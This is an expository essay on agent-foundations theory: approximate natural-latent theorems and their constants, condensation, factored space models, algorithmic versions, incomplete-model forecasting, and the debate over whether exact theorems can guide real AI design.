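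To see how much the constant matters, consider two observables of one bit each. Gillen and Harwood had pointed out that two deterministic latents are always available. Copying X₂ has a total error of H(X₂ | X₁), and a constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂). These add up to the entropy of X₂, which is at most 1 bit, so one of them has an error of at most 0.5 bits. The theorem is certain to improve on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below 0.5/C:

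| Constant C | Total stochastic error must be below |
|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.00028 bits |
| 698 | 0.00072 bits |
| 96 | 0.0052 bits |
| 1.948 (no smaller C is possible) | 0.26 bits |

The same problem arises with the die whose chance of a six can be anything from 0 to 1. The exact chance is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of about 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. A constant latent has a total error of just 3.9 bits, and rounding the chance to ten bands reduces the total to about 1.6 bits, much closer to the bound of about 2 bits that C near 2 would give.

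The proof also explains very little so far. Lorell considered it too ugly to write out in prose, didn't try to explain where 1771 came from, and hadn't studied its internals closely. It doesn't give a practical way to construct f either, and Lorell still wants a constructive proof. One commenter asked whether some missing theory would make the proof short, or whether the conjecture was simply unnatural. The Lean proof doesn't settle this. One researcher involved expects that a proof of a nearly tight bound would reveal much more about the structure of the problem. If the true constant is 2, a proof that gives 500 probably has little to do with why the theorem is true.

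The failed 2025 proof was more informative in this respect because it explained how merging values that lead to the same predictions might turn a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. It was also readable enough for two outsiders to find the mistake. The Lean proof gives a much better reason to believe the theorem, and later theorems can rely on it even if no one has read it. But it offers little help to a theorist who wants to change the error measure or weaken an assumption.

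### Why the bound covers a sum

A researcher working on extensions wanted a stronger theorem, where the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy error may grow by a constant factor. That version is false, as shown by a counterexample from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that again uses a fair bit and a copy with a 10% chance of error.

Suppose Λ equals X₁ with probability 1% and is blank otherwise. The observables share 0.531 bits of information, and Λ accounts for 1% of it, so the mediation error is 0.526 bits. The redundancy error is 0.0047 bits, which is 1% of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X₁ that remain once X₂ is known.

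A deterministic latent that mediates this well can't be constant, because a constant leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained. Any function that isn't constant has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. The two observables have four possible pairs of values. Each value of each observable leaves two of these pairs possible, and a function that separates those two adds 0.469/2 bits to the error. These four comparisons link the pairs in a ring, and a function that isn't constant must cut at least two of the links. The smallest redundancy error of any allowed function is therefore 100 times that of Λ. If Λ shows X₁ with probability 0.1%, the factor is 1,000.

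A stochastic latent can mix two strategies by tossing a coin, but a function has to choose one. Adding the errors removes this problem, since the constant latent's total error is 0.531 bits, almost the same as Λ's 0.530. Allowing a fixed amount of extra mediation error would also help, because the constant latent then qualifies whenever Λ reveals X₁ rarely enough. So the sum isn't just a convenience of the proof, although a version that weights the mediation error differently may also be true.

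### Two agents 50 bits apart

Even with a perfect constant, the translation theorem would still require Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can happen when their probabilities differ.

Alice and Bob both model a channel whose input X₁ and output X₂ are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, but gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to the two being independent. Bob's probabilities are reversed. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the hypothesis the other favors.

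For Alice, the input string is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is at most about 10⁻⁹ bits, which is a million bits times the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output is useless. For Bob, an empty latent is natural, and its mediation error is about the same size. So both latents are almost perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none. Longer strings make this difference arbitrarily large.

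Alice and Bob disagree substantially, even though fifty bits is small next to a million. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to its maximum of 1 bit, because observing the channel once would show whose hypothesis was right. This suggests that KL divergence is the wrong way to compare two agents.

However, Jensen-Shannon divergence also has a weakness, because it can be small when two agents' latents differ greatly. Suppose Bob is now certain that input and output are independent, and Alice agrees except for a 1% chance that the output copies the input. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.005 bits. Bob's empty latent is exactly natural. Alice can use a latent that equals the common string if input and output match and is blank otherwise. Her latent mediates almost perfectly, and its redundancy error is 0.08 bits for each observable. On average, it also contains about 10,000 bits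 of information, none of which is in Bob's latent. The KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's does reflect this disagreement, since it is about 10,000 bits.

Several readers doubted that robustness is desirable here. One gave the example of neuroscientists with two rival theories of the brain. A short paper with a decisive experiment contains very little information compared with a brain, yet it should change which concepts they use. Another expected such abrupt changes, as in phase transitions, and only hoped they would be rare. A third thought a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis, along with the hypothesis's probability. These are good reasons to think Alice and Bob are behaving sensibly, but they don't give Alice a way to translate her concepts into Bob's.

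A better choice of latent does help. In the original example, with the 2⁻⁵⁰ probabilities, both agents could use the latent that equals the common string if input and output match and is blank otherwise. This latent is natural for each agent to within 10⁻¹³ bits. Alice expects it to contain a string and Bob expects it to be blank, but they agree on what each value means. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* reaches a similar result by resampling the observables. The resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. An addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, which grows with the number of observables.

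*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) starts instead from a single latent for a mixture of several distributions. If small changes in the mixture's weights don't affect how natural the latent is, it is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The redundancy error for each distribution is at most the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight, and the mediation error has a similar bound. For a distribution with a weight of 1/4, a mixture error of 0.001 bits gives an error of at most 0.004 bits. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound is about 10¹⁵ times the mixture's error, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in the case that prompted the search for a repair.

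## Results that have been carried from one program to another

If differences in theorem style isolate research programs from one another, results should move only between programs whose styles are compatible. Several pieces of work from 2017 to 2026 test this, because each carried a theorem or method into a new setting.

### Condensation

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, who has worked at MIRI, published a theory of concepts called condensation. Like the theory of natural latents, it concerns the conditions under which two agents who organize the same data well must end up with the same concepts. The theorems about natural latents give each agent a single latent variable, while Eisenstat allows many, each contributing to only some of the observables.

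*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Ordinary compression minimizes the total amount of text, which tends to produce an unreadable mess, but here the text also has to be sorted.

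For a small clustering example, put four points on a line with positions 0 to 7. One coin toss chooses the left or right half of the line for all four. Points 1 and 2 form one cluster and points 3 and 4 another, and a toss for each cluster chooses a quarter of the line within that half. A last toss for each point chooses one of the two positions in its quarter. A theorist could store the results in separate notebooks for each point, in one big notebook, or in a notebook for each toss. The costs in bits are:

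| Question | One notebook per point | One big notebook | One notebook per toss | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is point 1? | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Where are points 1 and 2? | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Where are points 1 and 3? | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Where are all four? | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

No scheme can cost less than the entropy of the answer, and the notebooks for single tosses reach this minimum for every question.

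Eisenstat's conditioned score is a slightly less strict version of this measure. One latent is above another if it contributes to all the same observables and to others as well. The score for a question is the sum of the entropies of the relevant latents, each conditioned on the latents above it. Suppose a cluster's notebook records which quarter of the line the cluster is in. That takes 2 bits, but one of them identifies the half, which the clerk has already fetched, so the score counts only 1 bit.

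A condensation is perfect if, for every question, its conditioned score equals the entropy of the answer. By Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, this happens exactly when every observable by itself determines all the latents that contribute to it and each latent depends on the others only through the ones above it. By Theorem 5.15, two perfect condensations of the same data agree in the sense that any latent in one, taken together with everything above it, determines and is determined by the matching bundle in the other. The latents above must be included because one theorist may record a cluster's quarter directly, while another records only which quarter of the half it is in.

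These exact theorems apply to almost no cases, for the same reason as the exact theory of natural latents. If a point lands on a random position even 1% of the time, every combination of positions is possible and no perfect condensation exists, although knowing any one point still leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about which half was chosen.

Eisenstat's approximate result, Theorem 6.8, covers such cases. Its basic step is the central bound for natural latents, applied in a new setting. The example of the noisy points shows this when Alice and Bob each condense them.

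1. Alice's latent for the half is almost determined by point 1, and also by point 3.
2. Bob's latents for point 1 determine that point, so they almost determine Alice's half. The same is true of Bob's latents for point 3.
3. The only latent on both of Bob's lists is the one that contributes to all four points. If the lists share at most ε bits once that latent is known, it determines Alice's half to within ε + 2 × 0.045 bits.

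If Bob's latents meet the independence condition exactly, the bound is 0.09 bits. Isolating a latent in a more complicated model can take more than two groups of observables. With k groups that each reveal the latent to within δ bits, repeating the same step gives a bound of kδ + (k − 1)ε. For ten groups, with δ and ε both 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.19 bits.

### What survives without perfection

Demski notes that some data have no good condensation, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a third variable for whether they match, which Garrabrant used to infer temporal order. Any two of these variables are independent, so a latent that can be recovered from either of two variables must be constant. But with separate latents, a question about all three variables takes 3 bits when 2 would be enough. With one shared latent, a question about a single coin takes 2 bits when 1 would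 be enough.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions that real data might meet and that still make the latents nearly unique. An "almost perfect" condensation has few latents, reveals each latent once enough of its observables are known, and nearly satisfies the independence condition. A further condition is that any two latents contribute to clearly different sets of observables. If two agents' condensations both meet it, their latents match one to one. If only one does, each of its latents matches a group of the other's. If neither does, each latent is still determined by a few of the other agent's. Eisenstat states these consequences informally.

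A random walk shows why two agents' latents can't always be matched one to one. At each step the walk moves up or down by 1, and each agent's latents are copies of the walk's position at chosen times. Alice records the position at step 500, which has an entropy of about 5.5 bits. If Bob records the position at step 520, his value leaves about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If Bob's finer latents also include the positions at steps 496 and 504, only 1.5 bits remain. Neither choice of times is better than the other, so the agents can translate only between one latent and several.

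A low conditioned score implies the reconstruction and independence conditions with no increase in error. In the other direction, errors add up over the latents. The four points have seven latents, and satisfying the conditions to within ε guarantees only that the score for all four points is within 10ε of perfect.

### Between condensations and natural latents

In 2026 researchers proved conversions in both directions. One conversion starts from a condensation whose score is within ε of perfect for every question. It takes some of the observables and bundles together all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The chosen observables are independent given this bundle to within ε bits, so the bundle mediates between them. The redundancy condition holds only in a weaker form. All but one of the chosen observables are enough to recover the bundle to within ε bits, but a single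 observable may not be.

For the four points without noise, the bundle contains the half and both quarters. Any three points include one from each cluster, so they determine the whole bundle. Point 1 alone gives no information about the other cluster's choice, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

Recovering a natural latent in the usual sense requires that almost no information be shared by some of the chosen observables and missing from the others. Points 1 and 3 meet this condition, with the half as their natural latent. Points 1 and 2 also meet it, with the half and the quarter together as theirs. The four points taken together do not meet it. One condensation can therefore contain several natural latents, each for a different group of observables.

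The reverse conversion needs no extra condition. Given a natural latent Λ, make it the latent that contributes to every observable, and give each observable a latent of its own that copies it. The conditioned score for a set of observables X is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ).

The sum exceeds H(X | Λ) by the mediation error, and H(Λ) + H(X | Λ) exceeds H(X) by the redundancy error. If both errors are at most ε, the score is within 2ε of perfect. For the two batches of die rolls, the errors were 0 and 0.005 bits, so the score is within 0.005 bits of perfect.

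In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other follows from Eisenstat's agreement theorem, once each natural latent is expressed as a condensation. Both theories measure errors in bits of entropy, so their results have compatible forms. The condensation paper noted their similar aims, but nobody had worked out the connection when it came out.

### Factored spaces

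In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restate finite factored sets in terms of random variables, the usual language of statistics, instead of partitions. They want one model to include variables at several levels of abstraction. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a picture is a function of the pixels.

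Causal graphs can fail to represent the right independences when one variable is a function of another. Let X be the list of all the particles' energies, Y their mean, and Z a thermometer reading equal to Y plus some noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and also independent of Y given X, because X determines Y. Independences that come from a graph always obey the intersection axiom, so these two would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together. But Z depends on Y, so no graph shows exactly the right independences. Structural independence, the paper's name for orthogonality, doesn't obey the axiom and so can represent both conditional independences along with the dependence of Z on Y.

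Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any of Pearl's graphs into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values. If a bit A influences a bit B, there are three factors: A, the value B takes if A is 0, and the value B takes if A is 1. Two variables are then structurally independent exactly when the graph implies they are independent, and one variable is before another exactly when it is the other's ancestor. The classical theorem about independence in graphs becomes a special case of the theorem about factored sets. The number of factors grows quickly, though, since a binary variable with ten binary parents needs 1,024 of them.

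Moving to random variables therefore loses nothing, but it doesn't add any tolerance for error. None of the paper's listed contributions is an approximate result, and its main theorem is again an exact equivalence over all distributions that make the factors independent.

The theorem requires exactness, which limits how it applies to abstraction. Temperature fits because it is an exact function of the particles' energies. But measuring the temperature in one corner of a room gives the temperature in another corner only approximately, and the theorem does not cover approximate relationships.

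### Program length in place of probability

Natural latents also have a version for Solomonoff inductors, in which the length of the shortest program that produces a string replaces entropy. Let x₁ and x₂ be two strings of data. A string λ mediates between them to within ε bits if, once λ is given, knowing x₁ shortens the shortest program for x₂ by at most ε bits. Another string λ′ is redundant to within δ bits if programs of at most δ bits compute it from x₁ alone and from x₂ alone. The proof of the central bound carries over, and its conclusion is that some program of about

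ε + 2δ + overhead

bits computes λ′ from λ.

The chain rule for entropy is exact for probabilities, but carrying it over to program lengths adds an error term that grows with the logarithm of the lengths, about 20 bits for strings of a million bits. A modified definition reduces this term to a constant, but the constant depends on the programming language. As Demski explains, any general-purpose language is at most c bits worse than any other code, where c is the length of a program that decodes the other code.

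The constant c doesn't grow with the data, but it can still be large. An interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another might take 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, although a few hundred bits can be enough in a language designed for the purpose. If λ′ is a concept that takes 1,000 bits to write down, a bound of ε + 2δ + 80,000 is true but uninformative, because 1,000 bits suffice even without λ. The constant can also include the bits needed to describe the concept itself. For example, a decoder that contains the whole text of Wikipedia can "compress" Wikipedia to an empty file. Two agents whose languages have different texts built in may therefore disagree about which strings are simple.

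The constant stops mattering when there is enough data. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob disagreed by 50 bits about whether a channel copies its input. If each string has a million random bits and the output matches the input, Bob needs only about 50 extra bits to describe the output as a copy, and doing so saves him almost a million. Both agents then use the common string in their shortest descriptions. If the strings have only 20 bits, describing the output as a copy saves Bob fewer bits than it adds, so he and Alice describe the same data differently.

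The original theorem required two agents to assign exactly the same probabilities, with no error term. This version relaxes that requirement, but part of its error is an unspecified constant, so it is more like a limit theorem, with a guarantee that is useful only when there is a lot of data. It is also harder to check, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every string.

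A small overhead can also be repeated for every latent. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. The natural description has one latent for the 70% and a separate latent for each bit. Each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but a string that records it must be at least 1 bit long. For 1,000 bits the excess is about 119 bits, and it grows with the data, so the best-scoring description either leaves out the 70% or groups bits together. A more complicated version, which Gillen attributes to Eisenstat, avoids this problem. The top latent assigns probabilities to the other latents, and the score counts each of them as the negative logarithm of its probability, which need not be a whole number of bits.

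### Forecasting with incomplete models

The clearest case of a borrowed method is *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017), which uses the market from logical induction to predict a sequence of observations. Its models, like the hypotheses in Kosoy's later work on bandits, describe only part of the environment, so they can capture simple features of an environment that is otherwise too complex to model. For example, if every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before, a forecaster should learn the repetition even if the other bits follow no pattern.

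An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in it. Suppose a noisy sensor outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires only that each output always has a probability of at least 10%. If the forecast gives 2 a probability of 2%, a share that pays $1 when 2 appears costs 2 cents. Under every distribution in the model, the share is worth at least 10 cents on average, so a gambler who buys it gains at least 8 cents on average without needing to know which distribution is correct. Kosoy proves that such a profitable bet exists whenever the forecast is too far from a model.

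The forecaster then sets prices so that all the gamblers together make no net profit, which also keeps each gambler's profit bounded. The resulting theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models. With probability one, the forecasts converge to every model on the list that the true environment satisfies, and there can be several.

In Kosoy's version, the gamblers bet on random observations instead of sentences that a proof will settle. The forecasts are probability distributions over infinite sequences, so the proof needs a more general fixed-point theorem than Brouwer's. A logical inductor is a program, however slow, but Kosoy sets aside computing time and proves only that suitable prices exist, not that a program can compute them. The user also has to choose in advance, in effect, how far into the future the forecasts should be reliable.

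The idea of a market had moved from sentences to observations, but the theorem was still a limit theorem. Appel and Kosoy's small market gave a rate only in 2025. Restricting the hypotheses was enough to get it, so the market method itself doesn't rule out a rate.

### Where results have not crossed

Citations across programs are also rare. One of the nine references in Kosoy's paper is to logical induction, and Eisenstat's condensation paper mentions natural latents. The related-work section of *Factored space models* discusses causal graphs, causal abstraction and deterministic constraints, but none of the other programs. *Logical Induction* came first, so it couldn't cite the rest. The four papers therefore contain two cross-program references. One coincided with a mathematical transfer, and the other was followed by a transfer within about a year. A missing citation doesn't show why two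 programs stayed separate, so each gap has to be examined individually.

Kosoy has argued that the natural abstraction program needs learning theory, with bounds on how much data and computation an agent needs. The style of the theorems explains little of this gap, because the central bound would turn any rate for a learner's errors into a rate for the translation error. The program lacks a learner, since its theorems about natural latents take the probability distribution as given. Even for the die, an agent couldn't learn the distribution by counting outcomes, because there are about 10⁷⁷⁸ possible batches of 1,000 rolls. But an agent that knows the die is one of two kinds can identify it from a single batch. The amount of data needed therefore depends mostly on the class of hypotheses, which is part of learning theory but not of the theory of natural latents. Bounds on computation are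 missing too, since entropy doesn't measure how hard a translation is to carry out.

The theorem's exact style does make it harder to carry over in one respect, because it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. A rate for each learner separately could not replace this assumption, because of examples like the two agents 50 bits apart. The theorem would need a different measure of disagreement, or latents that both learners can interpret in the same way.

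Whether results carry over between factored sets and natural latents depends on the direction. For example, a factored set might have one factor for the temperature of a gas and other factors for the disturbances in each of two distant chunks. The histories of the chunks overlap only in the temperature, so the chunks are orthogonal given the temperature, which therefore mediates between them with no error. If some quantity can be determined from either chunk to within 0.01 bits, then by the central bound the temperature determines it to within 0.02 bits. If the factors are independent only to within 0.001 bits, the bound becomes 0.021 bits. An exact theorem can thus supply a condition that an approximate theorem requires.

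Carrying results from natural latents to factored sets is much harder. Natural latents supply independences that hold to within ε in a single distribution, but inferring a factored set requires exact independences. As the two-bit device showed, an error too small to notice can reverse the inferred order. The difference between approximate and exact theorems is therefore a real barrier here. The objects also differ, because a factored set has to account for every distribution and so can't be fully inferred from any one of them.

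The same barrier separates logical induction from factored sets. At every finite time, a logical inductor's prices contain errors that may make sentences look slightly dependent even if they are independent in the limit. Garrabrant developed both subjects, so a lack of people who know both can't explain this gap. Such a lack doesn't explain the gap between factored sets and natural latents very well either, since Leon Lang and Eisenstat both worked on *Factored space models*, and Lang had helped write out full proofs of Wentworth's early theorems in 2023.

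The number of researchers probably matters more for easy steps that nobody has taken. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic, and counts Eisenstat among them. Kosoy's group had two members. Four programs can borrow from one another in twelve directions, so there may be only about one researcher for each direction. The conversions between condensations and natural latents needed only the basic rules of entropy, but nobody worked them out until someone took them up during a research residency. Such delays should shrink if language models keep taking over this kind of work, as they did with the extension of Lorell's theorem to many observables. Someone would still have to decide what a learner of natural latents is supposed to learn, and from which class of hypotheses.

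## How much use is a theorem whose conditions never hold exactly?

Few of the theorems' conditions hold exactly in real AI systems, and researchers disagree about whether the theorems can still be usefully applied to them. Richard Ngo gave this dispute its usual name, "realism about rationality", in 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that tracks the dispute. Ngo used the term for the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define precisely, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on every detail of an organism and its surroundings.

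### How errors grow from level to level

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, restated the disagreement in terms of layers. People build complicated things in layers, each relying on the one below without attending to its details. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can count on getting the sum without thinking about machine code. Shah claims that an imprecise theory can support one layer above it but rarely two or more. For example, the theory of evolution is enough to conclude that overusing antibiotics may breed resistant bacteria, but that conclusion follows directly from the theory, so it is only one layer up. Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) lists Shah's claim among the main objections to MIRI's theoretical research.

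Shah thinks real AI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories, because a theory would first have to change machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the system. Shah also expects these theories to remain imprecise, but holds all these views with low confidence.

Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Garrabrant, accepted part of the argument, agreeing that every extra level adds requirements that can fail. If five levels have three requirements each, and each requirement independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all fifteen hold is about 46%. But he argued that if a theory is mathematical and comes with error bars, people can design the next level to tolerate some faults. A computer can keep working when a few transistors fail because its designers allowed for this.

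Which of them is right depends on what each level does to an error. Starting from an error of 0.01, the possibilities include:

| Error after one more level | 1 level | 2 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 96ε | 0.96 | 92 | 82 million |
| 2√ε | 0.2 | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | below 10⁻⁴⁹ |

The central bound for natural latents is twice a redundancy error. The best constant so far in Lorell's theorem is 96. Kenig and Suciu's method gives roughly the square-root bound for one implication about single bits. The last row describes a system that runs three copies of each component and uses the majority result.

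If the error doubles at each level, the guarantee is still useful after a few levels. If it grows by a factor of 96, the initial error would have to be about one in a million to leave an error of 0.01 after two levels. But much of this growth may be an artifact of the proof. The true constant could be as low as 1.948, in which case an initial error of 0.01 would grow only to 0.038 after two levels.

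Shah doubted that theories of rationality would come with error bounds tight enough to use, and pointed out that theories of how deep learning generalizes mostly lack them. Later results are mixed. For the mislabeled die, the central bound was 0.091 bits, close to the true value of 0.081, but Kosoy's fully explicit regret bound did not improve on the trivial one until about 33 million rounds.

The last row of the table supports Filan, but it assumes that the copies fail independently. If all three fail together 1% of the time, the majority vote is also wrong 1% of the time. A false assumption in the underlying theory is likely to cause this kind of shared failure, because it affects everything built on the theory in the same way.

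Filan concluded that the more levels there are, the more exact the first ones should be. This is a reason to want small errors in the first levels, but an exact theorem doesn't provide them, because it removes the error only if its conditions hold exactly. For the three nearly identical bits, the conditions failed by 0.0074 bits and the conclusion failed by 0.987 bits in a single step.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) defines a precise theory as one that scales to two or more levels. Imprecise theories fail to scale by definition, which leaves the questions of whether a precise theory of agents exists and whether it would apply to the systems people build. David Manheim had proposed a better criterion two years earlier, in reply to Rice. He argued that every level loses some predictive power, and that the advantage of a precise theory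 is being able to calculate how much. In his example, behavioral economists describe people more realistically, but nobody can work out how the remaining inaccuracies affect a whole market. Economists therefore often do better by assuming perfectly rational agents, because they can at least begin to estimate how wrong that model is. The function f(ε) in a theorem with an error term is such an estimate.

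Another response is to reduce the number of levels. In the same discussion, Kosoy described three plans for using theory:

- Plan A is a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned, or at least a solid base of theory and evidence, as in cryptography.
- Plan B is an impractical algorithm with such a proof, and a practical one that informal arguments and experiments suggest is equally safe.
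- Plan C is enough theory to model every way the system could fail, and informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

Shah was more optimistic about these plans because they directly concern the AI system that people will eventually build. Plan B is also the clearest case of a theorem being useful when its conditions don't hold. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, a method that learns a table of values for each action in each situation and provably converges. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and Kosoy knew of no convergence guarantee for it. The theorem helped people design the practical algorithm, but they can't use it to determine whether that algorithm will work.

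### Is the exactness just tidying?

Wentworth (2018), in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, defends exact theorems by arguing that many of their conditions are there only to keep the mathematics simple, and that relaxing them gives a slightly weaker theorem with the same central idea. In his view, critics who object that a condition is unrealistic often, but not always, make the mistake of attacking this "boilerplate".

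His first example is a theorem that certain functions become addition when their inputs and outputs are suitably transformed, as multiplication does when you take logarithms. He describes the conditions as the function being continuous, monotonic and unaffected by the order of its inputs, and says that the core of the theorem still holds if the function isn't monotonic.

But the theorem also requires that it not matter how the inputs are grouped, and this condition is essential. Averaging two numbers meets all the conditions he lists, but no rescaling g can turn it into addition. Averaging x with itself gives x, so g(x) would have to equal g(x) + g(x), which makes g zero everywhere. It is hard to tell which conditions are only technicalities without going through the proof.

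A critic in the comments made a similar point about Wentworth's examples from decision theory. The critic wrote that whether the weaker theorem keeps the central idea "is exactly what is at issue", and the weaker theorem, unlike the strong one, often has no proof.

One of those examples is completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two options. Wentworth treats it as boilerplate in the standard expected utility theorem, because if someone has no utility function over some set of outcomes, others can still exploit them using only those outcomes. The critic didn't dispute this example at first, but later challenged another commenter to show how anyone could exploit a person with incomplete preferences.

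In 1962, Robert Aumann published a weaker utility theorem that doesn't require completeness. It still provides utility functions, but they are no longer unique. Suppose someone prefers A to B to C, and X to Y to Z, but can't compare the two groups. If A, B and C have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, then X, Y and Z could have 30, 20 and 10, or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both assignments fit all the person's preferences, but X has a higher utility than A in the first and a lower one in the second.

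One commenter sided with Wentworth and considered this a small loss, but didn't think that anyone could exploit a person merely for having such gaps. Wentworth had called exploitation the core. So the theorem still holds without completeness, but Wentworth loses part of his reason for caring about it.

Even a robust theorem is little help if its conditions fail badly. Another commenter gave the example of Aumann's agreement theorem, by which rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree. The commenter called the theorem robust to small changes but said that such agreement doesn't happen in reality. Someone answered that it happens whenever a person believes what a friend tells them about an event at the friend's university. A third commenter replied that this takes mutual trust, which is missing across deep ideological divides, where agreement would matter most.

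Sometimes a conclusion also holds well beyond its theorem's conditions. The world models that Richens and colleagues extracted were accurate on average even for agents about which the theorem guaranteed nothing. Wentworth's argument would lead us to expect this, but it took an experiment to find out.

By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were calling robustness to approximation error crucial for practical use. That is consistent with the 2018 post, which already claimed that realistic versions of exact theorems exist. The later papers prove such versions, as the critic had demanded. But Wentworth had conceded in the meantime that finite approximation was harder than he expected, and the record since then is mixed:

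- The translation theorem fits the boilerplate argument well. Its approximate proof follows the same steps as the exact one and adds up the errors.
- The intersection axiom doesn't fit it at all, as the three nearly identical bits showed.
- The theorem that turns stochastic latents into deterministic ones is in between. Its conclusion survived with a constant, but the idea behind the short exact proof, dividing the possible pairs into blocks, did not.

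Wentworth's argument is therefore a reasonable guide to which approximate theorems are worth trying to prove, but a much less reliable reason to use an exact theorem before anyone has proved its approximate version.

### Frictionless surfaces and infinite cylinders

One defender of agent foundations has compared the field's simplified models to the frictionless surfaces that physics courses start with before adding friction. The comparison works best where someone knows how to add what the simplified model leaves out.

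John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the formula for a body falling through a medium whose resistance is proportional to speed. After t seconds the speed is

gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. Without resistance, only the first term, gt, remains. If k is 0.01 per second, ignoring resistance overstates the speed by 0.5% after one second, 5% after ten seconds and 58% after a hundred. Physicists can therefore calculate when the simple formula is good enough.

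Norton distinguishes two ways to use the simple formula. As an approximation, gt is an inexact description of the real body. As an idealization, it is an exact description of a different body, one falling in a vacuum, that resembles the real one. Both work in this case. Trouble can start when the idealized system is the limit of a sequence of real ones, because the limit may behave differently from everything in the sequence or may not exist. Norton compares the ratio of surface area to volume for three growing shapes:

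- A capsule is a cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends. As it gets longer, the ratio approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. The infinite cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule.
- As a sphere grows, the ratio approaches zero. But there is no infinite sphere, since no point in space is infinitely far from a center.
- If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction only, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape it approaches is again the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

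In the last case, 2.36 is an excellent approximation for a long ellipsoid, but studying the infinite cylinder instead gives the wrong number.

Wentworth has compared the theory of agents he wants to statistical mechanics, in a remark quoted by Rice and Manheim. In principle, physicists could calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. Norton's main examples come from the same field, where physicists often treat a gas or crystal as infinite. Every finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite chain can start moving spontaneously. Physicists add conditions to the infinite model to exclude such behavior, and they know which to add because they already know how finite systems behave.

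Theorems with error terms are approximations in Norton's sense, because ε and δ describe the actual distribution of the observables. The exact theory of natural latents is an idealization, and it can fail in the same way as the stretched sphere. For example, the error is half a bit when Gaussian measurements are nearly identical, but zero when they are exactly identical.

An exact factored set is an idealization of a system whose factors are slightly dependent. Reasoning from structure to independence is safe, like reasoning from the infinite cylinder to a long capsule, because the error in the conclusion is at most the error in the factors. But it isn't safe to infer structure from data. In the device with input Y and output X, X was 0 in 55% of cases when Y was 1. If we move that figure towards 50%, Y remains the input throughout, but at exactly 50% we would infer with Garrabrant's method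 that X comes first. General position rules out this limiting case, much as physicists' extra conditions rule out the problematic chains, but it doesn't rule out values close to 50%.

No program can compute the perfectly coherent prices that a logical inductor converges to, so a perfectly coherent reasoner is a poor idealization of the inductor when the question involves what a machine can do. The limit theorem can still supply an approximation, but it doesn't establish when that approximation becomes good enough. Regret bounds avoid this problem by describing the learner at a finite horizon.

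AIXI is the most extreme idealization. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Such an agent has to be larger than its environment and typically doesn't reason about itself. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so more computing power never turns it into AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly as a contrast. They feel they understand how it works and want the same kind of understanding of agents that are part of the world.

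### Neither mathematics nor science

Even a good error term doesn't show that a theorem describes the right thing. Altair's *Agent foundations* explains why this is hard to check. Scientists form theories to explain what they observe and test them on new observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand something real with almost entirely mathematical methods, and is still working out which mathematical objects to study. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and mainly need to understand it better.

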